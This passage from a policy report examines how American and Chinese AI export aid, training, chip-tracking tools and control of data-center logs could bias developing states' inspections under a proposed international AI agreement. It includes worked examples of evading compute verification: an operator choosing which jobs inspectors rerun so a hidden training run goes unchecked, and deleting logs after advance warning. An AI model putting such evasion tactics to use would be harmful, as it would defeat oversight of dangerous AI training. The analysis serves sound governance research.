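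The executive order makes the Secretary of State responsible for helping partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules that suit American AI systems, and for analyzing foreign rules that might make American products less competitive. Someone doing both jobs has a reason to recommend light regulation. A duty to keep detailed logs and admit inspectors costs companies money, and an adviser could easily see it as a trade barrier. However, the order does not mention international inspections, and American officials might well support strict ones if they covered Chinese-supplied sites too.

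This advice could weaken checks in a different way from China's. An official who followed China's advice to put sovereignty first might object only to foreign inspectors, while one who followed the American advice might also object to the cost of national inspections. Officials would be biased if they called a rule too heavy only when an American company had to follow it.

### The case for a deal with Kenya

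The Trump administration also signs Technology Prosperity Deals, which are non-binding memorandums between the White House science office and a partner government. They contain more on governance than the export packages do. By June 2026 the United States had signed four, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, all rich countries. The deals cover joint research, technical standards, AI policy and exports of full-stack packages. Working groups of officials from both sides usually carry them out.

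Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, argues that the United States should sign its next Technology Prosperity Deal with Kenya. Kenya has a national AI strategy, a lively technology industry and interests that align with Washington's, and the two governments are already talking about AI. American companies find it hard to expand in Africa because rules differ from country to country, finance is scarce, and power and networks are often inadequate. Munga thinks a deal between the governments could ease these problems in ways that no single company can, and that other African countries could then adapt the deal.

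One argument is that the United States has been late to offer AI help. Munga writes that it still has no structured AI partnership with Africa, whereas China's 2024 pledge of $50 billion to the continent included twenty digital infrastructure projects. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the AI supply chain, had fourteen signatories by May 2026, none of them African.

Critics say some Technology Prosperity Deals merely repackage sales that companies had already arranged. Munga accepts that this may be true in some markets, but thinks the deals would do more in Africa, where companies face greater obstacles. Munga also warns that unrelated disputes can disrupt the deals. The United States paused its deal with Britain during a trade dispute, and a health agreement with Zambia stalled after American negotiators linked it to minerals. A national authority that relied on such a deal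 to train its staff could lose that training because of a tariff dispute.

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced plans for a 1-gigawatt data center in Kenya. The American and Kenyan governments both backed it. By September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, partly because too few customers wanted the computing power, according to IFP. Munga concedes that the project has run into difficulties but still considers it a useful model for using Gulf money to bring American technology to African markets.

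If Microsoft and G42 built the site at that size, it would matter a great deal to an AI agreement. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a gigawatt would power 500,000 chips, a hundred times as many as either site in the imaginary state. With chips like those in the first section's example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than six days, so an inspector who came once a month could miss all of it. Kenyan officials would also have to deal with an American company, an Emirati one and any customers who rented chips from them, so it would not be obvious whose site they were checking.

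### Do the packages suit poor countries?

IFP cites the Kenyan project as a warning against packages the size of a whole data center, which many developing countries don't need and couldn't fully use. It recommends cloud services from nearby countries or an "AI in a box", a small bundle of hardware and software that a customer can run on its own premises. Chinese companies already sell such bundles, mostly to buyers in China, but Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, advertise one in nearly 70 foreign countries.

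IFP first submitted this advice in December 2025, and the department's later rules partly meet it. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer can choose to buy just some of them, and the new route for single deals drops the full-stack requirement. Size may therefore be less of a problem than it first appeared. Price could still be a problem, because the rules don't require companies to sell anything cheaply.

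Another objection is that the program will support sales that companies would have made anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the program as a tool of foreign policy rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, an essay on the April call, argues that commercial interest draws consortia toward easy markets and that politics pushes the program toward deals that officials and well-connected companies already favor. CNAS (2025), another think tank, advised spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

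There is some evidence for this worry. According to IFP, American companies made more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States in 2025, before the department had selected any packages. The largest deals also go to rich states. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar. But we can't learn much from worldwide totals about countries where American companies have hardly invested, which is where a guarantee or an introduction might make a difference.

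Whether a deal would have happened without American help also matters for impartiality. If American credit made a data center possible, the host government has a reason to keep Washington happy, and its inspectors may feel pressure to do the same. If the company would have come anyway, the government has less reason to please Washington, though it may still worry about upsetting the company.

The critics mostly want the program to favor large developing countries. IFP would give priority to contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Its main criteria include an economy of more than $150 billion and a population of more than 50 million. Zambia, which co-chairs the UN Group of Friends with China, falls far short of both. This approach is sensible if the goal is to win large customers, but it would leave many small states to choose between a Chinese offer and whatever American companies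 found profitable. Each of those states would have the same vote as Brazil in a UN negotiation over inspections.

Supporters say the program was never meant to be charity. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that exports would support American jobs and spread American standards. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, calls sub-Saharan Africa "still genuinely contestable" and argues that companies must do the work of winning markets themselves, with federal finance and diplomacy making their offers more competitive. On this view, it is reasonable to leave training to the sellers, because a company that wants repeat business has to make its product work.

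The program could also help states that never buy a package, by giving them a second bidder. A government that can choose between Huawei and Microsoft can push harder for lower prices, local jobs or readable usage records than one with a single offer. IFP thinks even modest public support can help, because loan guarantees lower borrowing costs and insurance attracts investors who would otherwise stay away.

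It is too early to know which side is right, since the department chose the packages less than three weeks ago. IFP proposes judging the program by how soon data centers open, how heavily customers use them and whether they renew their contracts, rather than by the sums announced at signing. Inspectors could also compare the usage figures with power consumption. If a data center was reported as half idle while drawing full power, its operator would need to explain the mismatch.

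## What do developing states accept, and how dependent does it make them?

Most developing states use AI models and cloud services from abroad, but few host the large data centers that an AI agreement would mainly cover. According to the World Bank, as of June 2025 high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in shared data centers, which rent space to several customers. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries had 5 percent, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent.

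### How many states would have much to verify?

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), looked for AI chips at nine leading cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. Cloud companies group their data centers into "regions", clusters of large, linked sites. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the companies' 225 regions had AI chips, and those 132 were spread over 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suitable for training AI models, and the other nine had chips suited only to running them. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips in these regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

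The 24 countries include the United States, China and several rich states, so the number of developing states on the list must be well below 24. The true number could be higher, because the count leaves out smaller cloud companies and private sites. It could also be lower, because a cloud company may offer a type of chip without having many of them. The OECD, which keeps a similar count, warns that its data show which chips are available in a place but not how many.

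The list is probably growing. In 2025 Amazon opened cloud regions in Mexico and Thailand, and Microsoft opened them in Indonesia, Malaysia and Chile, according to S&P Global (2026), though a new region does not always come with AI chips. Among emerging markets, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment in data centers, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group.

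Government projects vary just as widely in size. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 projects that governments have backed to strengthen their own AI capabilities. One in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips, almost as many as either site in the imaginary state. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for computing equipment that it will share with other African universities. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the grant would buy about 100 chips, few enough for an inspector to count in a morning.

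### Whose chips and companies?

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of them by value and Chinese companies 5 percent. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 percent and the Chinese share rounded to zero.

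These figures probably understate China's role, because information on Chinese projects was scarce. The researchers also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total value. Every AI project in their data that disclosed its graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip, used American designs, including projects with no other visible American partner.

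Owning the building therefore gives a state only partial control. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Some American companies now sell "sovereign" products that keep data and models inside the customer's country, but Stanford University's HAI institute finds that these often change how the customer depends on the seller without ending that dependence. *Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that Africa's four biggest technology economies admit in their AI strategies that they rely too heavily on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta.

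### Which models do developers choose?

China does much better with models. Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing open-weight models, counted 151,448 derivatives (adapted versions) of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, against 82,506 for Google's, Constellation Research reported. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Google had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, but Alibaba may count downloads from other websites too, so the Hugging Face derivative counts are a fairer comparison.

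Downloads and derivatives don't measure use very well. One company's software can download the same model thousands of times, and some derivatives are little more than compressed copies. The totals also cover the whole world, including Silicon Valley. The evidence for Africa is mostly journalism. The New York Times reported that thousands of African developers had turned to Chinese models within a year, to build legal services in Kenya, teaching tools in Nigeria and chatbots in Ghana.

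Qwen's popularity with developers does not seem to have carried over to government projects yet. CNAS found 25 state-backed model projects that disclosed which open-weight model they started from, and 14 of them used Meta's Llama. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, came fourth, behind Meta, France's Mistral, and Google. The sample is small and includes rich countries.

Uganda's Sunflower is an exception. The country has more than 40 languages, and commercial chatbots don't cover many of them. Sunbird AI, a nonprofit in Kampala, worked with the government on a model for these languages, and Uganda launched it in October 2025. *Sunflower* (2026), the paper about the project, describes two versions, both built on Qwen 3.

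For newer work, Sunbird used Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run, fit on a phone, and can handle speech as well as text, which helps where many people cannot read. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues from this case that developers pick Chinese models because they are affordable and suit the job, not to side with China, and that they would accept an American model on the same grounds.

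However, Sunbird AI has continued to use Qwen. Its published models include a newer Sunflower built on Gemma 4 and another built on Qwen 3.5. This supports Munga's argument better than switching entirely from Qwen would, because a developer that can work with both families does not depend much on either.

A downloaded model can still carry its first developer's influence. Sunflower was adapted in Uganda from Alibaba's Qwen. When the China Media Project, a research group, questioned it in Luganda, a Ugandan language, Sunflower gave balanced answers on Taiwan's history but called China a democracy and avoided criticizing its human rights record. It also attributed Ugandan legislators' high pay to their hard work, but that answer probably came from the Ugandan adaptation, since Alibaba's own Qwen models freely mentioned the public controversy over the pay. The test was small, with each question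 asked three times, and slanted answers don't give Alibaba a way to switch the model off.

### What can a provider take back?

The kinds of help differ greatly in how easily a provider can withdraw them. The table starts with the easiest.

| Help | What the provider can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud service or model | The whole service, within hours | Its own data, if it has copies |
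| Chips | Replacements, repairs and upgrades | Installed chips, until they fail |
| Loans | Money not yet paid out, and the next loan | What it has already bought, and the debt |
| Training | Future courses | Skills, while the trained staff stay |
| Downloaded weights | Future versions | The current model, indefinitely |

On June 12, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The US government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A clinic in Kampala whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 would have lost it at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as an escalation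 in Washington's use of export controls. The order did not single out any state for punishment, but if the US government can cut off all foreigners in a day, it can presumably cut off one country.

A state would have more time if it owned and ran its own chips. If 5 percent of a site's 5,000 chips failed each year and the state could get no replacements, about 4,300 would still work after three years. These would fall behind newer chips but could still keep a health service's chatbot running. The state would lose this protection if a foreign company operated the site, because the company could lock out its customers without touching the chips.

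Donors can easily stop providing training. According to Lawfare, the status of the American government's 2024 partnership with technology companies on inclusive AI is now unclear, and the future of the foreign aid agency's program on responsible AI is uncertain. Officials who had already attended courses would keep what they learned, but a course on today's chips and models may be out of date within a couple of years.

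A lender has the most leverage before it pays out a loan or when the borrower needs to refinance. Downloaded weights give their developer very little leverage, since Sunbird could keep adapting its copies of Qwen even if Alibaba stopped publishing models.

### States that take from both sides

Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data center operators in only five of the 123 countries in their data: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. American companies typically had the larger share by value, except in Namibia, where the shares were equal. Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by value, in eight countries, and American companies were in 26.

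An authority with only one foreign provider could still be biased, for example by treating that provider more leniently than local companies. But outsiders would find the bias harder to detect, because they could not compare how the authority treated American and Chinese sites.

More states may soon have both American and Chinese data centers. Amazon and Alibaba each opened a cloud region in Mexico in 2025, S&P Global reports. Brazil could become a much larger case. It was a founding signatory of WAICO, the new AI organization in Shanghai, and Chinese firms announced about $41 billion of data center investment in Brazil in 2025, according to Aykut and colleagues. By comparison, North American firms announced $35 billion for all of Latin America and the Caribbean from 2016 to September 2025.

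The Brazilian figure of $41 billion needs some caution, because the same paper records only $6 billion of announcements in the region from all of East Asia and the Pacific up to September 2025. Unless the two figures count investment differently, most of the $41 billion must have come in the last three months of the year. Companies also don't build everything they announce. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12 percent of projects, with higher rates in some countries, including Malaysia, Nigeria and Kenya.

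Indonesia also signed the WAICO agreement, while relying on American companies for much of its new capacity. Microsoft and Oracle opened cloud regions there in 2025. Microsoft's $1.7 billion investment plan from 2024 includes AI training for about 840,000 workers, 168 times the 5,000 places Xi promised to all developing countries together. Most of those workers will probably take short courses unrelated to inspections, but the comparison shows that American companies can offer a great deal of training even though the US export program treats it as optional. Indonesia's relative dependence on the two countries is harder to measure, because investment announcements don't cover Chinese equipment in networks that local companies own.

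### India and the Gulf states

India and the Gulf states are also expanding their technology offers to developing countries, according to Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, so the choice is no longer only between Washington and Beijing. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, saw India's February 2026 AI summit as a chance to try new forms of cooperation among developing countries. India also accepts plenty of help itself, including a $17.5 billion data center investment from Microsoft.

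The Gulf states have more money to invest. Companies from the United Arab Emirates announced $2 billion of data center projects in Africa from 2016 to September 2025, according to Aykut and colleagues. Companies from East Asia and the Pacific announced twice as much, and North American companies announced $13 billion. An essay in Foreign Policy suggests that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could supply computing power to much of Asia and Africa.

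Other suppliers would largely offer American technology. If a Kenyan ministry rented Nvidia chips from an Emirati company, the US government could still affect the service by refusing export licences for more chips. The ministry would also have to consider Kenya's relations with the United Arab Emirates.

### Does a second provider make a state freer?

Gulf governments seem to think that a state that can turn to Beijing need not accept whatever Washington demands, and vice versa. According to The Week (2026), they use American chips for the most advanced work and Chinese open-weight models for much of the rest, partly because those models need no American license.

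The opposing view is that such a state must satisfy two governments. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* warns that American export controls could force Gulf states to choose between the United States and China if Washington stopped companies from deploying advanced systems in countries that also had Chinese partners. The American export packages already exclude Chinese firms, though a buyer may still deal with them separately.

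Which view is right depends on whether one provider can replace the other. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in the next five years, and the two decisions are independent. A state with one provider has a 10 percent chance of losing its service. If it has two and either can do the whole job, the chance falls to 1 percent, because both would have to withdraw. But if the service needs both, perhaps because a Chinese company runs it on American chips, the chance rises to 19 percent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since one power might leave because the other had arrived.

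States can realistically switch between models, as Sunbird's work with both Qwen and Gemma shows, but they mostly can't yet replace their supplier of advanced chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term. A Gulf state with American chips and Chinese models has two providers, but the models can't replace the chips if deliveries stop. Huawei's Ascend chips could become a substitute if Huawei made enough of them for export and they ran the same software well.

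Brookings (2026) recommends that states diversify their suppliers and insist on portability, the ability to move data and software from one company's systems to another's. States would have to pay to maintain a second system, or at least to keep testing that a move would work, which Brazil can probably afford more easily than Namibia.

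## How could a provider's help bias a state's checks?

Help biases a state's checks only if it changes what officials look for, what they can find, or what their government is willing to report. It could do so in four ways. A government may fear losing the help. Training may steer officials toward some violations and away from others. Equipment may work better on one provider's systems, or send information to its maker. And the company that runs a data center may decide which records inspectors get. The evidence for all four is indirect and comes from trade disputes, spying cases and chip controls.

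### Fear of losing the help

Suppose inspectors in the imaginary state with two data centers discover a hidden training run at the Chinese-supplied site. They tell a minister, who knows that a Chinese bank will soon decide on a loan for the national power grid. Fear of losing the loan could make the minister reluctant to report the violation, even if nobody in Beijing has made a threat. A minister waiting for an American license for the next shipment of chips might be just as reluctant to report a violation at the American-supplied site.

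Sometimes a provider makes an explicit threat. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, he said, discriminated against American technology. He also complained that the taxes gave China's largest technology companies "a complete pass" (Butler 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). Although this dispute wasn't about inspections, a president could easily say the same about an inspection report that named an American company and no Chinese one. Canada had dropped its digital tax that June to placate Trump, while the European Union refused to discuss its digital rules, and Britain kept its tax and still got a trade deal. A small state that needs American chips would have less to bargain with than any of them.

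A simple model shows what the minister has to weigh. Let *q* be the chance that the provider retaliates if the government reports the violation, and *L* the cost of that retaliation. Let *d* be the chance that someone catches the government hiding the violation, and *S* the cost of being caught. A government that cares only about these costs will report when:

q × L < d × S

With invented values of 0.3 for *q*, 100 for *L*, 0.2 for *d* and 60 for *S*, the government expects to lose 30 by reporting the violation and 12 by hiding it, so it hides it. If the inspectorate then gets its own cameras and shipping records, raising *d* to 0.6, the expected loss from hiding rises to 36. The government now reports the violation, although it depends on the provider as much as before.

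The bias comes from the state treating the two providers' sites differently. A state that gets help from only one provider has no retaliation to fear from the other and will report the other's violations. A state that depends equally on both may hide all violations, which would make its checks impartial but useless. The model leaves out a good deal, including honest officials and a government's own interest in preventing dangerous AI, and ministers will not know the four numbers it uses.

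Retaliation would also hurt the provider. A company that cut off a data center would lose a customer, and other customers would notice how it treated a state that had kept its promises. The American and Chinese governments would presumably both have joined the agreement, and either might be glad to learn that one of its companies had secretly broken it. This is a good reason to expect little retaliation when a company has acted alone, but a much weaker one when the provider's government ordered or tolerated the training run. The other power would most want to know about that kind of violation.

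### Training that shapes what officials look for

Inspectors have limited time, so they tend to look for the violations they have learned to recognize. This can lead them to favor one provider even if they neither fear nor like anyone involved.

Chinese training might direct officials' attention to models' answers. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that a think tank under China's industry ministry has published a safety benchmark (a standard set of tests) that covers "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty and historical issues. An official who learned AI safety from these tests might check a chatbot's answers about Taiwan but not the chip logs. But it is unclear whether any Chinese course for foreign officials uses the benchmark. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to compete harder with China over AI rules,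 so they have reason to choose a striking example.

American training might concentrate on smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Officials who had learned to catch smugglers would check serial numbers and look closely at Chinese customers. They might overlook an American company that kept all its chips in the right place but used them for a forbidden training run.

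In Papua New Guinea, one side's help paid for a close look at the other side's equipment. Huawei built the country's National Data Centre, which opened in 2018, with a $53 million loan from China's Exim Bank. The country's cybersecurity center then commissioned a review of the data center, which a contractor hired by Australia's foreign ministry wrote. Australia had also helped to fund the cybersecurity center, according to the Australian High Commission's *Launch of the National Cyber Security Centre*. The review found that outsiders could easily intercept the data and that the central network switches were not behind firewalls, according to the NZ Herald. The firewalls had reached the end of their supported life two years before the building opened.

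Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements. The review reportedly suggested that Huawei had left the gaps on purpose, but the NZ Herald pointed out that the project may simply have been underfunded and badly planned. Few government departments ever moved their data there. Australian funding does not make the findings wrong, since anyone can look up when a firewall went out of support. A sponsor's views are more likely to affect the judgment of whether an old firewall means espionage or a small budget. A fair test of bias would have the same contractor review a Western-built system by the same standard.

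Such help continued in July 2026, when Papua New Guinea, Australia and the United States held a week of events on cybersecurity and AI for Pacific officials, according to the Australian High Commission's *Digital Transformation Summit and Pacific Cyber Week kicks off in Port Moresby* (2026).

Much of what officials learn at one provider's sites would also apply at the other's. Someone who has counted Nvidia chips can count Huawei's Ascend chips, and an inspector who has found a gap in one company's logs will look for gaps elsewhere. Poorly trained officials might miss violations at both providers' sites, so even training that focuses on one provider's sites could improve the checks. But the skills carry over less well when the work requires knowing a particular company's software.

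### Tools that cover only one provider

Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, has a program called Fleet Intelligence that helps data center operators monitor their chips. Operators install it on their own machines, and it sends data on the chips' use, settings and errors to a website that Nvidia hosts. It can also check a chip's location from signal delays, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

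On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the program at cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the program already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

If the authority in the imaginary state could use these records, its officials could track all 5,000 chips at the American-supplied site remotely. The program would give them no information about Ascend chips at the Chinese-supplied site, which would put the American provider at a disadvantage. If the authority could not use the records, the Commerce Department might know more about the American-supplied site than the host state did.

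The gap may widen if Congress passes a bill that Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported on in mid-November. The bill would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. It is meant to stop smuggling to China, but it would also make American-designed chips easier to locate than Chinese ones anywhere in the world.

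Nvidia says the program can only read data, not change how a chip works, and that customers will be able to examine the code of the part they install. It also says its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. These protections are useful, but the company described the service as optional in 2025 and has since made it compulsory for some customers. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about backdoors, so distrust of foreign equipment is not confined to the West.

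### Equipment that reports to its maker

Equipment could also bias checks by letting a provider learn when inspectors were coming and what they had already found. Two well-known cases, one about China and one about the United States and West Germany, suggest how this might happen.

China built the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa as a gift, and it opened in 2012. Huawei supplied most of the building's computer systems and the Chinese government paid for them, according to New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous African Union sources, reported that computers in the building had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, and that a search had found microphones in desks and walls.

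China's ambassador called Le Monde's report of Chinese spying on the African Union's headquarters preposterous, according to the South China Morning Post's *Did China bug the headquarters it built for the African Union?*. Speaking in Beijing beside China's foreign minister, the head of the African Union's Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, said the allegations were "totally false", Africanews (2018) reported. But a former African Union official later said Le Monde's story was accurate, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2020). The African Union had also bought its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them, according to Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter*.

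If the former official is right, the African Union found the problem, fixed it and publicly denied it. The same official said the organization was unlikely to protest about a second breach in 2020, when suspected Chinese hackers stole footage from its security cameras, because China was too important in keeping the organization running. Chinese technicians had quickly repaired its network after a power failure that June. "Attacking the Chinese, for us, it's a very bad idea," the official said. The official was describing a fear of losing help, but is a single anonymous source. The African Union's denials don't settle the matter, because it would have issued them whether the story was false or true but embarrassing.

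The other case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought it together in 1970. They rigged many of the machines so they could easily read customers' messages. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest, according to a Washington Post account that the Daily Herald carried as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

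The evidence here is much stronger. The Washington Post worked from the CIA's internal history, whose authenticity American and German officials did not dispute. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines.

Crypto AG also shows how hard it can be to prove that equipment is rigged. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police about the tampering. Swiss military experts did not obtain a suitable machine from abroad until 1982, and a year later they concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits did not match its manual. GPDel believes that the Swiss government itself never received weak machines, and stresses that because the company worked in Switzerland,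 Swiss experts could examine or even influence its designs. A developing state that buys AI chips from California or Shenzhen is unlikely to have that option.

Nobody in either case was trying to evade an inspection, so both show only that a supplier could learn an authority's plans. The supplier might not even need to have built the equipment. The China Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* argues that Chinese hackers would have found a way in no matter who had built the headquarters. The 2020 breach supports this, since the hacked servers were in an older complex across the road. Advance warning would help with some violations more than others. A few days might be enough to delete a log, but moving 5,000 chips unnoticed would be much harder.

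### Operators who control the logs

Inspectors will often have to rely on the operator's own records to learn what the chips did. An operator can hinder inspectors without forging these records. It can keep logs for a month instead of a year, supply them in a format that only its own engineers understand, or refuse to release customers' data because of the law in its home country.

A provider's help can bias checks because it often determines who operates a site. In the imaginary state, an American company runs the American-supplied site from abroad, while local engineers maintain the Chinese-supplied one. Inspectors could call in the local engineers the same afternoon, but might wait weeks for an answer from the American company's lawyers. The American-supplied site would then be harder to check even if the company had nothing to hide.

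Who chooses the sample also matters. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 computing jobs, 20 of which are really parts of a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 50 jobs at random and rerun them, they have about a 65 percent chance of checking at least one of those 20. If the operator picks the 50 jobs, it can leave out all 20, and the inspectors' report will look just as thorough.

Measuring power consumption doesn't fully avoid the problem. Scher and Thiergart think it would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code to learn what each kind of job looks like. But this access again requires the operator's cooperation.

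Local operators also control their logs, and a national bank with its own data center could be as obstructive as any foreign company. Control over logs therefore makes verification difficult everywhere, but it biases the checks only when some operators cooperate less than others or the authority demands less from some of them. American-supplied sites may even have better records than most, because Nvidia and the Commerce Department now want to know where the chips are.

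### When equal totals hide unequal checks

The same help can make a provider's violations easier to find and harder to report. Suppose one provider has trained the inspectors on its own systems and also lends their government money. Its rival has done neither. With invented numbers, the chances that the authority finds a violation and that the government then reports it might be:

Provider's sites: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

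Rival's sites: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Suppose there are 100 violations at the provider's sites and 100 at its rival's. The inspectors find 80 of the provider's violations, and their government hides 40 of those, so 40 are reported. They find only 40 of the rival's, and their government hides 4, so 36 are reported. The state is close to impartial in the sense of giving like violations the same chance of being found and reported. But this is only because the inspectors' greater ability to find the provider's violations happens to nearly offset their government's favoritism in hiding them.

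Fixing only one of these problems would widen the gap between the two companies' totals. If the inspectors learned the rival's systems and found 80 percent of violations everywhere, the rival's total would rise to 0.72 while the provider's stayed at 0.40. If the government instead stopped protecting the provider and reported 90 percent of all findings, the provider's total would rise to 0.72 while the rival's stayed at 0.36. Either change would expose more violations, but the disadvantaged company could fairly complain that the checks had become more biased. The totals would be equal, at 0.72, only if the state made both changes.

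An inspectorate that received only the final reports would see 40 violations from one side and 36 from the other. It would have no reason to suspect either problem unless it could also see the inspectors' findings as they stood before their superiors read them.

### How the two offers compare

The American and Chinese offers would work through the four channels differently.

| Channel | American help | Chinese help |
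|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing help | Strongest where a state needs more chips or uses a closed model | Strongest where a state needs loans or Chinese engineers; weak for downloaded models |
| Training | Mostly from companies, about their own products | Government courses with more emphasis on governance and sovereignty |
| Equipment | Tracking software that covers only Nvidia's chips | Huawei networks that may carry the authority's own messages |
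| Control of logs | Often with a company abroad | With a cloud company, or with whoever runs a downloaded model |

For large data centers, fear of losing American help is probably the stronger pressure at present, because most states have no other source of advanced chips. But more outsiders have records of American chips, so a government that hid a violation involving them might be more likely to get caught.

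The reporting model can show this, again with invented values. Suppose a state would lose 100 if American help ended and 50 if Chinese help ended, with a 0.3 chance of retaliation either way. The expected loss from reporting is 30 for an American violation and 15 for a Chinese one. If the chance of being caught is 0.6 at the American-supplied site and 0.2 at the Chinese-supplied one, and being caught means a loss of 60, the expected loss from hiding is 36 for the American violation and 12 for the Chinese one. The government would report the American violation and hide the Chinese one, even though it depends more on the United States. This result holds only if the outsiders with the records share them, and the Commerce Department might know about a violation by an American company and say nothing.

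Differences between models depend more on how people run them than on where they come from. In the earlier example, the ministry wants a chatbot for rural clinics, under an agreement that also covers how people use AI. If the ministry rents a closed model that runs on the maker's servers, the authority has one obvious place to ask for usage records, but it sees only what the maker provides.

If the ministry instead downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would not learn about an inspection through the model, which would remove much of the provider's influence. But any logs would belong to the ministry, so the authority would have a conflict of interest in checking another part of its own government. If the ministry kept no logs, there would be little to check.

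American and Chinese companies offer both arrangements, so a state that wanted less influence from providers could download models from either country if it had the chips and staff to run them.

### Bias against the provider

Help can also make a government stricter with the provider. Officials may resent a company that lectures them, overcharges them or brings in its own staff for the best jobs. A politician may win votes by standing up to a foreign power, and inspecting its data center is an easy way to do so.

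In the reporting model, this adds a gain at home from exposing the provider. In the first example, reporting cost 30 and hiding cost 12, so the government hid the violation. If exposing the company would gain the government 20 in popularity, hiding the violation would forfeit that gain and cost 32 in total, so the government would report it. But a government with still more to gain might accuse the company on weak evidence. It might also ignore the same violation by a local firm whose owners paid for its election campaign.

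Older grievances can matter more than recent help. After the Le Monde story, one African Union diplomat said of the Chinese that "at least they have never colonized us", according to The China Project's *China denies report of bugging African Union building* (2018). In that remark, the diplomat was comparing China with Europe's record in Africa, without addressing whether the spying took place. An inspector who felt the same way might be lenient toward a Chinese company that had given them nothing, and severe toward a European one that had been generous.

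Recipients can also object to help without becoming hostile. Papua New Guinea's technology minister has called for updating the country's cybersecurity cooperation with Australia to suit its own digital priorities, according to the PNG Department of ICT. A government that objects openly may be less likely to let frustration bias its checks against the provider's data centers.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials were checking a provider closely out of resentment or diligence. If officials visited the American-supplied site every week and the Chinese-supplied one twice a year, they might be trying to impress voters, following up a bad record, or choosing the site whose logs they knew how to read. Outsiders would need to know what the officials had asked for on each visit, and whether they had treated similar answers from the two companies in the same way.

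## Do states that police American AI chips treat all users alike?

A state that enforces American controls on AI chips cannot treat all users alike, because the controls single out Chinese companies. Even so, enforcing them is the closest states now come to AI verification, because officials have to learn how many chips came in, whether any have left and who is using the rest. Malaysia and Singapore have both faced such questions since 2025, and both have had reasons for and against pleasing Washington.

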